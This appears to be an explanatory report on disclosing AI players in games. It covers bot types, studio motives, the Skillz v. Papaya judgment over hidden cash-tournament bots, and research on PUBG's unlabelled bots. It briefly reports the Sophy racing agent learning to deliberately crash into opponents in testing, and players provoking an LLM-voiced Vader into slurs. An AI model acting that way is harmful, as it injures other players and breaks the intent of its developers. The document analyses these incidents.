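# Disclosure of AI players in multiplayer games and social virtual worlds

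## Kinds of AI player and kinds of disclosure

An AI player is a software-controlled participant in a role that a human could fill, such as an opponent in a race, the fourth member of a squad, or a stranger walking past in a virtual town. People who play multiplayer games usually call them bots. They also appear in social virtual worlds, where people meet through avatars, not necessarily to play a game. Disclosure covers whatever lets the humans present know that software is among them, which participant it is, or who operates it. Some studios label the character, some announce in a blog post that they use bots but don't identify them, and some disclose nothing.

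The usual industry term, non-player character (NPC), is broader than "AI player". *AI Companion Legislation in the United States*, by Irvin, Bhargava and Knox, defines an NPC as any character that no human player controls, including shopkeepers, quest-givers, and teammates and adversaries in multiplayer shooters. A player may well mistake one of these adversaries for another human player, but nobody mistakes a shopkeeper for one. In discussing disclosure, it therefore helps to reserve "NPC" for a character that belongs to the game's world and that nobody presents as a player.

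### The software behind the place

A scripted bot follows rules that a programmer wrote by hand, such as shooting when an enemy is in sight or retreating when health is low. *Logic Programming as Scripting Language for Bots in Computer Games* (2014) describes one such bot, κBot, for the team shooter Counter-Strike. The experimenters put seven copies of κBot on a server and invited casual players. The volunteers noticed that it behaved differently from an older, familiar bot and found it more realistic and harder to beat.

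A trained game-playing agent has no such script. Its developers use reinforcement learning, in which they score what the agent does as it plays and an algorithm adjusts it to raise the scores. Gran Turismo Sophy, a racing agent from Sony's research company Sony AI, learned to drive this way. *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (Sony AI, 2026) reports that a week before the agent's first exhibition race, in July 2021, internal tests showed it crashing into opponents on purpose. Nobody had programmed that behaviour, and the team had to change the scoring and train new agents. Sophy has been a permanent opponent in the console game Gran Turismo 7 since November 2023. It appears under its own name, so disclosure is hardly an issue there.

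Conversational characters speak lines that a language model generates on the spot, whereas older game characters used dialogue trees (menus of fixed remarks with fixed answers). In 2025 Epic Games, the company behind the shooter Fortnite, added a talking Darth Vader as a boss and squad companion. Google's Gemini model and voice software from ElevenLabs turned players' microphone audio into live replies in the voice of the actor James Earl Jones. Irvin and colleagues report that players almost immediately got Vader to swear and utter racial slurs. Vader is an NPC in the narrow sense, since no one thinks a person is controlling him, but the same technology could voice a teammate who appears to be human.

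A user-run agent is connected to the game by a member of the public rather than by the company, which may not know about it. *Jaxcalibur*, a hobbyist's forum post of August 28, 2026, presented a program of the same name that plays one format on Pokémon Showdown, a website for Pokémon battles. The program had trained over millions of games and had held first place on the public ranking for about 20% of the three weeks before the post.

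Jaxcalibur is also a trained agent, and commercial products mix the kinds too. In June 2026 KRAFTON, the publisher of the shooter PUBG: Battlegrounds, ran a public test of an AI teammate called PUBG Ally. NVIDIA, the chip maker that developed Ally with KRAFTON, explains that a behaviour tree (a branching set of fixed rules) handles movement, aiming and instant reactions in combat, while a small language model interprets the situation and composes replies. According to an interview that NVIDIA published, KRAFTON wants to call the result a "co-playable character" to distinguish it from NPCs. The label "bot" would be accurate for κBot, Sophy, Jaxcalibur and Ally, but a player who read it would still not know whether the AI responds to what players say or how well it plays.

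### Why companies add them

One reason to use bots is that a match for dozens of people can otherwise take too long to fill. In GamesRadar+'s *Battlefield 6 lead says "stick it out" on bots*, David Sirland, who leads work on that shooter, says bots enter only when a match takes too long to fill with 24 players per side, and that each human who then joins replaces one. Sirland said the alternative in thinly populated regions was waiting "possibly forever". Some players disputed this account, and FRVR reported complaints of bots that stayed for the entire match.

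Studios also add AI players to help beginners. Once a game has been out for some years, its remaining players are good at it, and newcomers lose repeatedly. Liangfei Qiu, a co-author of research on PUBG, describes this problem in University of Florida's *Video game AI opponents boost play time, gaming with friends* (2026). KRAFTON responded by adding AI opponents slightly worse than the average human. Epic did something similar in Fortnite in 2019, adding bots that players face less often as they improve.

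Letting people beat bots also has a commercial benefit. When two humans play, every win is a loss for the other player, and people who lose several times in a row tend to quit. An AI player can take those losses without quitting. *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games*, a study in *Management Science*, models this effect and treats bots as a "contentious" tool for influencing how long people keep playing. Its case study uses data from an online chess site, covering 5.4 million matches according to INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026). Compared with ordinary matching by skill, better pairing could raise engagement by 4% to 6%, or reduce the percentage of bots by 3%. Bots are therefore partly a substitute for good matchmaking. They may also work best on people who don't know they are playing one,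 which gives studios a motive to leave them unlabelled.

Bots can also fill worlds that would feel dead if they were empty. *Ten serwer World of Warcraft wymknął się wszelkim schematom* (Piwoński, 2026) describes a fan-run server for the online role-playing game World of Warcraft whose 1,800 players are bots.

Users who run their own agents have different motives. Jaxcalibur was a hobby project, but other people run bots for gain. JIPEL, a law journal at New York University, describes software that gathers and trades resources nonstop in online role-playing games, which causes inflation for everyone else.

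### What a player can know about one opponent

In a match with 20 places, 12 of them held by AI players, a human faces 12 AI players and 7 other people. The human cannot tell from these numbers alone whether a participant crouching behind a wall is a person.

If the studio gives no notice, players rely on custom, which can mislead them. GameSpot's *Yes, Fortnite Has Bots Now And No, They Aren't Very Good* pointed out that humans filled every place in a Fortnite match until Epic announced its bots. Players who assumed during that period that their opponents were human were right, but a season later the same assumption would often have been wrong, and nothing on the screen would have corrected it.

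A general notice discloses that AI players are present but does not identify them. Epic Games' *Fortnite Matchmaking Update* (2019), for example, announced that bots were coming, that they would "behave similarly to normal players", and that competitive playlists would have none. Epic gave no number. The player in the 20-place match learns from such a notice only that the figure behind the wall might be software.

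If the studio also publishes the number, the chance is 12 in 19, or about 63%. With one friend in the match whom the player knows to be human, it rises to 12 in 18. The number also changes what a good result means. Suppose the player beats three opponents, and suppose for simplicity that any three were equally likely. The chance that all three were people is 7/19 × 6/18 × 5/17, or under 4%. The player can be nearly sure of having beaten at least one AI player and still not know which. (The number has to be for this match. Where bots thin out with skill, as in Fortnite, an average over all matches would mislead beginners and experts in opposite directions.)

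An individual label is a mark that shows which participant is an AI player. If the figure behind the wall has one, the player can be certain that it is an AI. The absence of a label is a weaker signal, because a studio can label only the AI players it knows about. If one of the seven supposed humans is secretly running something like Jaxcalibur, the player will wrongly conclude that this opponent is human, even though the studio's labels are accurate.

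Players can also look for clues themselves. *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (2025) lists habits that give software away, such as picking up items without looking at them or reacting faster than a person could. Players can combine these clues with a published number. If AI players picked up items without looking at them five times as often as humans do (an invented figure), seeing an opponent do so would raise the odds that it is software from 12:7 to 60:7, a probability of almost 90%. But developers can remove such clues, for example by capping reaction speed, and a player who relies on them will sometimes accuse a human.

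Disclosure can also cover who operates an AI player, as well as its presence and identity. Who operates it may hardly matter in a friendly match, but it matters a good deal if the operator is also the company that holds the prize money, a rival contestant, or a laboratory recording the session.

### When the information arrives

Disclosing that a player is an AI is more useful at some moments than at others. Customers who know before purchase can decline the game. Players who know before a match can pick a different mode. PUBG has modes that only humans can enter, and players met PUBG Ally in a separate mode that KRAFTON offered as a chance to team up with an AI. A label or a spoken line at first contact lets someone decide how much to confide in a new acquaintance.

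Disclosure on request means answering truthfully when someone asks whether a participant is human. This lets players who would rather not know avoid finding out, but it informs only those who are suspicious enough to ask. If a bot cannot talk, the game would have to provide the answer in a menu.

Disclosure after a match comes too late to inform any choice about that match, but a player can still use it to work out what a win was worth. It can also happen by accident. Epic Games explained in *Matchmaking, Bots, Controls, and The Combine Update* (2019) that a player defeated by a bot would go on to watch another remaining player, and that the match would end if the defeated player was the last human. Under that rule, if a player in the 20-place match goes out in fifth place and the match ends at once, the last four were all AI players.

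A notice also has to reach people. Epic Games' support page *Are there bots in Fortnite?* consists of links to the two 2019 blog posts. Someone who started playing years later and never looked for that page has, in practice, not been notified.

### Who owes it

When a studio builds a bot and places it in its own match, the studio is the natural party to tell players, since it knows which places it filled with bots. In other arrangements, several companies each hold part of that knowledge. Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026) introduced a tool that lets outside developers put conversational characters into the games they build inside Fortnite. The developer writes the personality, Epic runs the platform and filters the output, Google's model produces the words, and ElevenLabs supplies the voice. The model supplier is probably the worst placed to inform players,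 because it cannot see how the character appears on their screens. Epic's three specific rules for developers using the tool forbid medical or mental health guidance, simulated romance and attempts to evade its safety systems. None requires a character to identify itself as an AI. Epic's documentation does make the platform responsible for providing a parental control over talking to AI characters and a way for players to report what one of them says.

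When a user runs an AI agent, only that user knows for sure that an AI is playing. Smogon's *Initial policy on bots*, which the community around Pokémon Showdown adopted in October 2026, will therefore require anyone who runs a bot to enter it in a register. Running an unregistered bot will be grounds for a ban. Smogon had not yet settled the details. Its stated aim is to make playing against a bot optional, but a register won't achieve that unless the site uses it to label bots or separate them from human players. Legislators are also starting to impose disclosure duties, such as the European Union's general duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI.

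### What is at stake

Most plainly, disclosure could protect informed choice, because some people want human opponents and would go elsewhere if they knew they were playing against AI. In ranked play, it could also protect fairness. A rating earned against 12 weak bots means less than the same rating earned against humans, and humans may have no chance against an opponent with inhuman reactions. Where players stake cash, it could protect their money, which was the concern in the judgment against Papaya Gaming over hidden bots in its tournaments. With teammates and acquaintances, it could help people trust the other party in proportion to what that party can and will do. Children may need more protection than a label gives. For the talking Vader, Disney said that players under 13, or under their country's digital age of consent if that is higher, would need a parent's permission.

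Labels also have drawbacks. A virtual town is less convincing when its 1,800 residents have "AI" over their heads. Beginners may be less encouraged by a first victory if they are told the loser was a bot, which is the main argument against labels for a studio that added bots to encourage beginners. Labels during a match can also spoil research on how well an agent plays against people who are behaving normally, or how people treat it when they think it is human, because people may play differently against something they know to be a machine. Telling them afterwards avoids this problem, but by then they have taken part in an experiment they had no chance to refuse.

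## Papaya Gaming's hidden bots in cash tournaments

Papaya Gaming, an Israeli company, makes mobile games such as Solitaire Cash and Bingo Cash, in which people pay to enter tournaments for cash prizes. From 2019 until late 2023, many of the competitors were bots, and Papaya repeatedly told players who asked that it did not use any. Its rival Skillz sued in March 2024 in the federal court for the Southern District of New York. A jury found for Skillz in April 2026, and in July Judge Denise Cote ordered Papaya to pay $719 million. GamesBeat's *Skillz (now Firy) wins $719M judgment against Papaya Gaming* calls this the largest false advertising award in history.

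Skillz relied on the Lanham Act, a federal law that lets businesses sue over false advertising, and on New York's law against deceptive business practices. It did not use the bot-disclosure laws that some US states have passed. The case is therefore a good guide to how far ordinary advertising law can push a company to disclose its bots to players.

### How Papaya filled a tournament

Skillz opened the first platform for cash games of skill in 2012. It mostly pairs two players of similar ability, and doing so quickly requires a large pool of customers, which the industry calls liquidity. Papaya entered the market in 2019 with no existing pool of players. It offered tournaments of up to 20 places, which are harder to fill than two-player matches.

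Each person in these tournaments plays alone on a separate board and the app compares the scores, so an opponent appears as little more than a name, a profile and a score. Papaya's app store pages and help texts, which Cote (2025) quotes at length in *Skillz Platform Inc. v. Papaya Gaming, Ltd*, promised everyone the same deck or layout.

A bot therefore did not have to play. The law professor Tushnet, in *false advertising in online games leads to over $700 million award*, reproduces much of the July 2026 ruling, which describes Papaya's bots as "essentially scores designated by Papaya's algorithms" and not artificially intelligent players. Papaya gave them usernames and profiles so they would pass for customers. They were still AI players, but a suspicious opponent had no movements or reaction times to study.

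Papaya used these invented scores in two ways. One was through "liquidity" bots. When someone had paid the fee and finished a game of solitaire but too few others had entered, these bots filled the remaining places so that the tournament could close. DWO's *Skillz v. Papaya*, a law firm's account of the judgment, notes that a tournament with 20 listed participants could consist of one human and 19 bots. According to an internal Papaya document, tournaments should finish promptly "so that players can use their winnings to enter additional tournaments".

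Papaya used "tailored" bots to fix results. It chose the rank at which one person, the "receiving" player, should finish, and set all the other scores to produce it, which required every other participant to be a bot. Suppose the receiving player scores 5,000 points in a hypothetical 20-place tournament. For the player to win, Papaya's software sets all 19 bot scores below 5,000. For the player to finish fifth, it sets four of them above. The player's skill produced the 5,000 points but had no influence on the rank, which determined the prize.

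Papaya used some tailored bots to let players on losing streaks win, so that they would keep entering cash tournaments. Some free games also give players easier bots after losses, but those players have no entry fee at stake.

### How much of the competition was real

Papaya ran 2.6 billion tournaments from 2021 to 2024 and used tailored bots in over 630 million of them, or about 24%. It had stopped using bots by the end of 2023, so the percentage must have been higher while they were in use. Each tailored tournament had only one human player, and Papaya had about 11 million human players over the period, for an average of about 57 fixed results per person, though heavy players surely had far more than occasional ones. About two-thirds of players, more than 7.3 million people, played at least one tournament that Papaya had set up for them to win, and over half played at least one set up for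 them to lose.

Bots also outnumbered people on the platform, by over 13 million to 11 million. The chance that a given opponent was a bot depended on how often each participant appeared, which these totals don't show. In a tailored tournament, every opponent was a bot. Counting both kinds, bots took part in about 90% of cash tournaments in early 2021 and in roughly half just before Papaya withdrew them.

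Papaya advertised that its tournaments had awarded $6.7 billion in prizes, but customers received about $2 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Skillz Seeks $700 Million at Trial For Papaya's Gaming Bots* (2026) reports that Skillz's lawyer told the jury the other $4.7 billion had gone to bots. Because the bots paid no entry fees, most of the advertised prize money never existed, and Papaya did not keep $4.7 billion in cash.

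The bots also gave Papaya a stake in who won. A 20-player tournament might have a $10 entry fee and $170 in prizes, including $80 for first place (again invented figures). With 20 humans, Papaya collects $200, pays out $170 and keeps $30 whoever wins. With one human and 19 bots, it collects $10, which it keeps if the human finishes outside the prizes. If the human comes first, Papaya pays out $80, for a net loss of $70. Papaya's website nevertheless stated that Solitaire Cash had "no vested interest in who wins or loses".

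Papaya defended that sentence. Its corporate witness testified that it made less money in sessions with bots, because bots don't pay to enter, and its experts concluded that the bots had increased the total prize money paid to humans. Even if both points are true, they don't support the claim, because a company that subsidises some wins to keep people playing still has an interest in which ones it pays for.

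### What players heard when they asked

Between 2021 and 2023, many customers asked Papaya whether their opponents were human. Disclosure on request should work in this situation, but Papaya replied over 200 times that "we do not use bots". One reply blamed rare cases of players using automated systems themselves. Cote also describes internal policies of passing complaints that mentioned "bot" or "AI" up to management and of removing Facebook posts about bots. Papaya closed the accounts of two players who had voiced suspicions. Its chief technology officer wrote that one of them "smells like trouble".

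Executives also responded to the suspicions by changing how the bots performed so that their profiles would look more human. An employee recommended that bots win by smaller and "less obvious" margins.

Papaya's corporate witness called the denials "an unfortunate mistake" by an outside customer-support firm. No executive supported this under oath, because they had all invoked the Fifth Amendment, the constitutional right not to incriminate oneself. According to Tushnet's summary of the later ruling, the denials were made at the executives' direction. After the judgment, Papaya's founder and chief executive, Oriel Bachar, gave an interview to the Israeli newspaper Globes. Weisberg (2026), in *מייסד פאפאיה גיימינג נלחם על האימפריה*, reports Bachar's defence that non-human players are a common tactic in the industry, along with the claim that Papaya had not operated in the dark. The second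 claim is hard to reconcile with 200 denials.

### Falsity

To win under the Lanham Act, Skillz had to show that Papaya had made a false statement, that the statement mattered to customers, and that it had hurt Skillz.

Papaya first argued that it had never stated in its advertising that every player was human. Kelley Drye's *Game Company Hit with $420+ Million False Advertising Verdict* reports that the court agreed in 2024 that Skillz had identified no expressly false statement, but let the case continue because words such as "players" and "individuals" could imply human opponents.

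By October 2025, when Papaya asked for a ruling without a trial, Cote was prepared to let a jury find the advertising literally false. An advertisement can be literally false "by necessary implication" if a reasonable customer could understand its words, in context, in only one way and that meaning is untrue. Papaya had promised "fair" and "skill-based" contests between "individuals" over the age of 18. The court presumes that a literally false statement deceived customers, but if a statement is only misleading, the plaintiff needs evidence of actual confusion or of egregious, deliberate deception.

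Skillz offered the denials and the closed accounts as evidence of deliberate deception. For evidence of confusion, its expert witness, the economist Andreas Groehn, surveyed 400 people who had played at least one of four games from the two companies. After watching a video advertisement for Solitaire Cash, 45.8% thought the game had only human players, and 60% thought so after reading a description that Groehn had assembled from Papaya's statements.

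Papaya objected that Groehn's survey had no control group. Judge Cote admitted it anyway, reasoning that reactions to words Papaya had never used would be irrelevant. That may be right for a lawsuit about Papaya's words, but the survey doesn't show how many people would have assumed their opponents were human without reading anything. That matters a good deal to a studio that doesn't say whether opponents are human.

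Papaya also argued that bots are so common in the industry that customers "fully expect" them. Cote replied that the argument did not engage with Skillz's evidence. The survey somewhat supports Papaya's argument, since 40% of people who had just read about matches with "other players" did not conclude that all of them were human. But customers who fully expect bots have little reason to write in and ask about them.

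### Would players have cared?

A false statement is material in advertising law if it is likely to influence a purchase. Skillz pointed to players who had closed their accounts because they suspected bots, and to a second survey by Groehn. Groehn asked 500 people what they would do if they learned that some opponents they had taken for humans in real-money games were bots. A random half were asked whether they would stop playing and the other half whether they would continue, to test whether the wording affected the answers. For comparison, Groehn also asked about having to wait an hour for the result of a game.

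| News given to respondents | Likely to stop ("stop" wording) | Unlikely to continue ("continue" wording) |
|---|---|---|
| Some opponents were bots | 66.8% | 51.2% |
| Results take an hour | 54.8% | 40.8% |

DWO quotes only the 66.8%, the figure most favourable to Skillz, which commissioned the survey. It comes from half the sample, and the other wording gives a result more than 15 percentage points lower. The comparison question about the wait also shows that many people will tell a survey they would quit over any annoyance. Bots put off 10 to 12 percentage points more people than the wait did.

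That gap matters because liquidity bots existed to spare players delays like the hour's wait. If the answers are a fair guide, Papaya had secretly replaced those delays with something its customers disliked more.

Papaya's best objection was that the survey question told respondents that opponents they had thought human were really bots, so some may have been reacting to the deception and not to the bots. Cote left this for the jury to weigh. The objection seems sound, and it limits what the survey can show about disclosure, because the survey measures how people say they would react to discovering hidden bots. A game that announced its bots from the start might lose far fewer players.

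### Harm, and a business that could not be honest

Skillz's revenue fell from $384 million to $152 million in the two years to late 2023, while Papaya's rose from $163 million to $461 million. These figures alone don't show that false advertising was the cause. Skillz's damages expert, Jim Bergman, tried to isolate its effect by comparing what each company had spent to acquire a paying user at a similar stage of growth. Skillz had spent 2.10 times as much. Bergman attributed the difference to bots and divided Papaya's yearly growth rates by 2.10 to estimate its growth without them. Growth of 210% in a year, for example, would become 100%. He estimated that bots brought Papaya $719 million in extra profit. To calculate Skillz's loss, he multiplied Papaya's extra revenue by Skillz's share of the rest of the market and, after further steps, arrived at $637.5 million.

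The estimate is weakest in assuming that bots explain the whole ratio. Papaya named other possible reasons for its cheaper growth, including a better interface, its social media strategy and its loyalty programmes. Cote again left the dispute to the jury, which awarded $420 million in damages, about two-thirds of Bergman's figure.

Papaya also objected to Bergman's comparison of the real company with a hypothetical one that used no bots. It argued that, since the wrong was false advertising, the right comparison was with a Papaya that kept its bots but dropped the false statements. On that view, most of Papaya's gains came from the bots, which were legal, so Skillz could not claim those gains.

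In the passages that Tushnet quotes, the court said that Papaya could not have stayed in business if it had disclosed its bots. Customers would not have wanted to play against bots. App stores and payment processors dealt with Papaya on the understanding that its tournaments were contests of skill and not gambling, and they would have turned it away if they had known about the bots.

The answer depends heavily on the cash prizes. Epic Games announced bots in Fortnite in 2019, and no app store had reason to treat the game as a casino. If a free game hid its bots, it would be easy to imagine the same game with honest advertising, so a rival would find it much harder to show that the false statements caused its losses.

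Skillz had also alleged in its complaint that the bots made the tournaments illegal gambling because Papaya, by controlling when they won, was acting as the house. The jury found false advertising and deceptive practices, and neither claim required it to decide whether Papaya ran a gambling business. *Skillz v. Papaya Gaming*, a commentary by the law firm Perkins Coie, overstates the verdict when it describes the jury as accepting the gambling allegation. Cote wrote in 2025 only that Papaya "may" have faced the rules for gambling platforms if it had been honest.

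### From $420 million to $719 million

Damages compensate the plaintiff, and disgorgement takes away the defendant's unjust profits. Skillz could not collect both for the same injury. The jury's disgorgement figure of $719 million was only advisory, but the judge adopted it instead of the $420 million in damages because damages alone would have left Papaya with part of its gain. Papaya had built its customer base with the help of bots, and players tend to stay on a platform they know. Papaya's own expert testified that its tournaments fell by only 20% after it switched the bots off.

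The $719 million is Bergman's full estimate, without the discount that the jury had applied to the estimate of Skillz's loss. The judge refused Skillz's requests to double that amount or to treble the damages, but added about $10.1 million in legal fees, partly because Papaya had obstructed the exchange of evidence. If disgorgement turns out to be unavailable, the ruling instead doubles the damages to $840 million. Papaya could therefore owe more if an appeal overturned only the disgorgement.

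### No ban and no notice

Skillz also asked for a permanent ban on bots in Papaya's tournaments. The court refused on July 29, 2026, because the wrong was false advertising, not the use of bots itself. Under this judgment, Papaya could bring its bots back if it described them truthfully, although app stores and gambling regulators might well object.

Skillz also asked that every user be shown a notice before playing, for six months, saying that Papaya had once used bots and denied it, and that a jury had found it liable. The judge rejected this request too, so the people who had played in tailored tournaments got no disclosure from the case. The judge reasoned that Skillz had not shown how many current users had ever seen the false advertising, which had ended more than two years earlier, "probably an infinity in the online gaming world". The notice would also have promoted Skillz over Papaya's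 other competitors and burdened customers with reading it.

Papaya had argued that the Lanham Act contains no general duty to disclose bots. According to DWO, the court rejected this argument as irrelevant because Papaya had made active misstatements. A company that promises human opponents therefore runs a greater risk than one that promises nothing, at least under this statute.

The statute also depends on a rival who can prove a loss, as Papaya found when it brought counterclaims against Skillz. Skillz had advertised "Play real people, NO BOTS, guaranteed!" and promised opponents of equal skill. Papaya alleged that both claims were false. It pointed to a Skillz developer guide with a section on using bots in games, and to a tool called the Determined Outcome Matcher, which activated when a player's win rate left its expected range. Cote's second 2025 opinion in *Skillz Platform Inc. v.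 Papaya Gaming, Ltd* rejected the counterclaims without deciding whether Skillz's statements were true. Papaya had no evidence of lost sales, and its own expert admitted that he or she had never analysed whether Papaya had been harmed. A false "no bots" guarantee could therefore survive a legal challenge if no competitor could prove that it had caused them a loss.

### AviaGames

Accounts of the Papaya case sometimes confuse it with Skillz's earlier suit against AviaGames, another maker of cash games. Skillz sued AviaGames in 2021 for patent and copyright infringement. JIPEL reports that Skillz also accused AviaGames of using bots to find matches faster, and that the court thought messages between AviaGames executives suggested the company had done so. AviaGames's chief executive, Vickie Chen, denied the accusation. Skillz won at trial in February 2024, and the companies then settled. GamesBeat's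 *Skillz wins $420M judgment in lawsuit against Papaya alleging bot fraud* explains that the $42 million award was for copying Skillz's intellectual property.

The verdict against AviaGames thus did not establish that it had deceived anyone about bots. Players made that accusation in a separate class action in 2023, alleging that AviaGames used "unbeatable" bots and "shark robots" that singled out people who had won a lot of money. In September 2024 a court refused to send their claims to private arbitration, but it did not decide whether the claims were true. Papaya, by contrast, did not dispute that it used bots, and the jury found that it had advertised falsely.

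### Appeal, collection and the players' share

The judgment may still change. CTech's *Papaya Gaming wins U.S. bankruptcy protection after $719 million ruling* (2026) reported in August that Papaya was preparing an appeal to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York. Papaya says the ruling contains material errors.

Skillz, whose parent company is now called Firy, is trying to collect from Papaya. An Israeli court paused collection in August but refused to put Papaya's first repayment plan to a creditor vote, because the plan relied only on future profits. In October a Delaware bankruptcy court barred Papaya from moving money out of its US accounts. The court had found that Papaya sent more than $70 million to Israel in the months before the trial, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *US court blocks Papaya from moving money out of the US* (2026). At a hearing in Tel Aviv on November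 17 about a new plan, the judge gave great weight to keeping Papaya in business and told Skillz, which opposes the plan, to propose a concrete alternative, according to Shafir's *תרנגולת שמטילה ביצי זהב* (2026).

Papaya agreed to pay $15 million, about 2% of what it owes Skillz, to settle a class action by players. *$15M Papaya Gaming Settlement Ends Class Action Over Alleged Use of Bots* sets out the terms, which cover US account holders who deposited cash between January 2019 and September 5, 2024. A court gave preliminary approval in October 2025 and scheduled a final hearing for March 2, 2026. Divided among all 11 million human players, the sum would be about $1.36 each, though fewer players are entitled to claim, and legal and administrative costs come out first. Active players who filed no claim were to receive their share as in-game currency.

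Regulators could go further than either lawsuit because they do not have to show that a rival lost sales. Perkins Coie expects that the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer protection agency) or state attorneys general may look into how such platforms disclose bots, but it does not report any actual investigation.

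## Announced but unlabelled bots in PUBG: Battlegrounds

Unlike Papaya, the publisher of PUBG: Battlegrounds announced its bots before adding them, but it gave only a general notice and did not label individual bots. Researchers have measured how people's play changed once they met the bots, so the game is a good case for studying whether a general notice is enough when players have no entry fee or other cash at stake.

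### What the publisher announced

PUBG is a battle royale in which up to 100 players land on a large map, search for weapons and fight until one player or squad is left. In April 2020 PUBG Corporation, the KRAFTON company that ran the game, announced bots for the console version to help newcomers. Joon H. Choi, who managed the console team, wrote that many newer players were eliminated early "with no kills – and oftentimes with no damage dealt", according to Video Games Chronicle's *PUBG Season 7 introduces bots on consoles*.

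The announcement also explained how the bots would imitate people. They would take the shortest route while avoiding hazards. According to DBLTAP's *PUBG Console Adds Bots in Update 7.1*, the bots would pick up short-range weapons early in a match and sniper rifles later, and players could dodge their shots as easily as a human's. The publisher hoped that beginners would survive longer and perhaps win a first "chicken dinner", the game's term for victory. Several players replied that they would uninstall the game.

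PC players got bots in May 2020, together with a Ranked mode that has none. Destructoid's *PUBG is testing Ranked mode on PC and bots aren’t invited* reports that bots appear only in normal matches, never join a human squad, and become rarer as a player's skill rises. Their number also depends on how many people are queueing. Only Ranked guaranteed human opponents, so people who wanted a casual match could still face bots. In a chat transcribed in PUBG Lookup's *PUBG responds to BOTS*, PUBG employee Brian Corrigan admitted that some players had no choice about playing with bots before the competitive mode arrived.

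Because the number of bots varied, players could not know from the notice how many to expect in a given match. Console players soon complained of matches with 80% bots, according to DBLTAP's *PUBG Corp Responds to Feedback About Bot-filled Matchmaking in Console Games*. Corrigan said the publisher had not intended matches in which the vast majority were bots.

In October 2020 the publisher changed the proportion of bots in console matches for more skilled players. Andrew Hall, who announced the change, wrote that the bots were also meant to improve matchmaking. A later developer letter, *Adjustment to the Map Selection System*, says that when players could choose their map, the less popular maps had longer waits and a higher proportion of bots. The publisher has continued to discuss the bots openly, but it still doesn't label them.

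### What players could find out

The main evidence on these bots is *Interlopers or Catalysts?*, a study in *Information Systems Research* by Zhechao Yang of George Mason University and Qili Wang and Liangfei Qiu of the University of Florida. The study describes the bots as deliberately less skilled than human players and hard to tell apart from them. The University of Florida makes the stronger claim that players had no way to tell who was human.

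In the early weeks, an observant player could have identified some of the bots in the middle of a match. GGRecon's *PUBG is infected with bots*, a guide from May 2020, told console players to look for opponents who appeared without parachuting in, never entered houses and ignored cover when shot at. Rock Paper Shotgun reported that the first PC bots could not jump or throw grenades.

Bots were easier to identify after a match than during it. According to *Online Appendices for “Interlopers or Catalysts?”*, players who review their game records can see which opponents were bots. PUBG therefore had a kind of disclosure after the match, but only for players who checked their records. The researchers do not report how many did.

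The bots may also have been much weaker than "just a little worse than the average human player", as they are usually described. The researchers use the average distance from which a player eliminates opponents as a measure of skill, because long shots are harder. This measure is rough, but the bots averaged only 2.7 metres, and 92.5% of the human players in the sample had a longer average before the bots arrived.

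### How the researchers measured the effect

Yang, Wang and Qiu recorded the weekly activity of 3,798 PC players from December 2, 2019 to August 3, 2020. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the changes in two groups. In an invented example, people who start meeting bots go from 20 minutes of play a week to 35, while people who never meet them go from 20 to 25. Something that affected everyone, such as a new season, presumably explains the second group's extra 5 minutes, so the researchers would attribute the other 10 minutes of the first group's increase to the bots.

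In the study, one group played only matches with bots after first meeting them, while the comparison group played only matches without bots. George Mason University's *Fake it until they make it* (2026) reports that players who met bots spent 49.3% more time in the game each week and 27.7% more time playing with friends. The second result is the source of the claim of 28% more "team play", but the number of matches with friends rose by only 8.8%.

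These percentages are less exact than they look. The appendices show that meeting bots made a player's average match about 21% shorter. If people had played the headline 16.7% more matches, each 21% shorter, their total playing time would have fallen by about 8%. That conflicts with the reported percentages, probably because the main model uses logarithms, which need an adjustment for weeks of no play. According to the appendices, percentages from such models can be unreliable. The appendices also include two alternatives, a Poisson model that handles zeros without the adjustment and a model that estimates the change in ordinary units.

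| Weekly change after meeting bots | Headline figure | Poisson model | Ordinary units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | +16.7% | +78.1% | +0.25 matches |
| Playing time | +49.3% | not estimated | +2.5 minutes |
| Matches with friends | +8.8% | +82.9% | +0.13 matches |
| Time with friends | +27.7% | not estimated | +1.5 minutes |

All the estimates show that the bots increased play, but the increase was small for the average person in the study, at roughly one match a month. Most people in the sample seldom played. Those who later met bots had previously averaged about 3 minutes a week, counting the weeks when they didn't play. An increase of this size is still valuable to a studio with a very large customer base.

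Waiting times did not change significantly, so faster queues do not explain the increase. PUBG averaged at least 190,000 simultaneous players during the study, and almost no match failed to start for lack of people. The bots on PC in 2020 were therefore hardly needed to fill matches and served mainly as opponents that players could beat.

A harder problem is that the researchers did not assign players to the two groups at random. People who play more normal matches are more likely to meet a bot, so keen players could end up in the bot group for reasons unrelated to bots. The researchers found no consistent link between players' earlier habits and who met bots or when. They also matched players with similar histories and got similar results. By their calculation, the result for playing time would hold if a hidden trait raised a player's odds of being in the bot group by a factor of 1.7, but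 not 1.8. Renewed enthusiasm for the game might be such a trait.

Players enter the first group in the week of their first match with bots, so they are certain to have played that week. The share of matches with friends jumps by 33 percentage points in that week and then settles at 8 to 11 points above the earlier level. The first jump is probably partly an artefact of how the groups are defined, so the later, smaller rise is better evidence.

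Beginners gained somewhat more than experienced players. The researchers split the sample by how many opponents people had eliminated per match, and the less skilled half showed an estimated effect about 31% larger on playing time and about 19% larger on the number of matches. Yang attributes the gain among skilled players to novices who stay and become worthy opponents. That may happen over years, but the study covers only about ten weeks after the bots reached PC, and better opponents would presumably have pleased the comparison group too.

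### From a win to a belief

The researchers' explanation centres on self-efficacy, a person's belief in their own ability to succeed. A beginner shoots an opponent who seems human, takes this as a sign of improvement, and keeps playing. The researchers call a related belief team responsibility, the feeling that one should contribute to the team. A player who expects to be useful is less embarrassed to join friends.

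To test this, they ran a mediation analysis, which separates the parts of an effect that pass through an intermediate step from the part that does not. One version examined the probability that a player quits. On the study's logarithmic scale, meeting bots raised measured self-efficacy by 0.324, and each unit of self-efficacy was associated with a 0.268 reduction in quitting, which gives an effect through self-efficacy of 0.087 (0.324 × 0.268). The same calculation for team responsibility gives 0.017 (0.034 × 0.494). A further 0.119 passed through neither. Self-efficacy therefore accounts for about 39% of the total effect and team responsibility for about 8%, so more than half has some other explanation.

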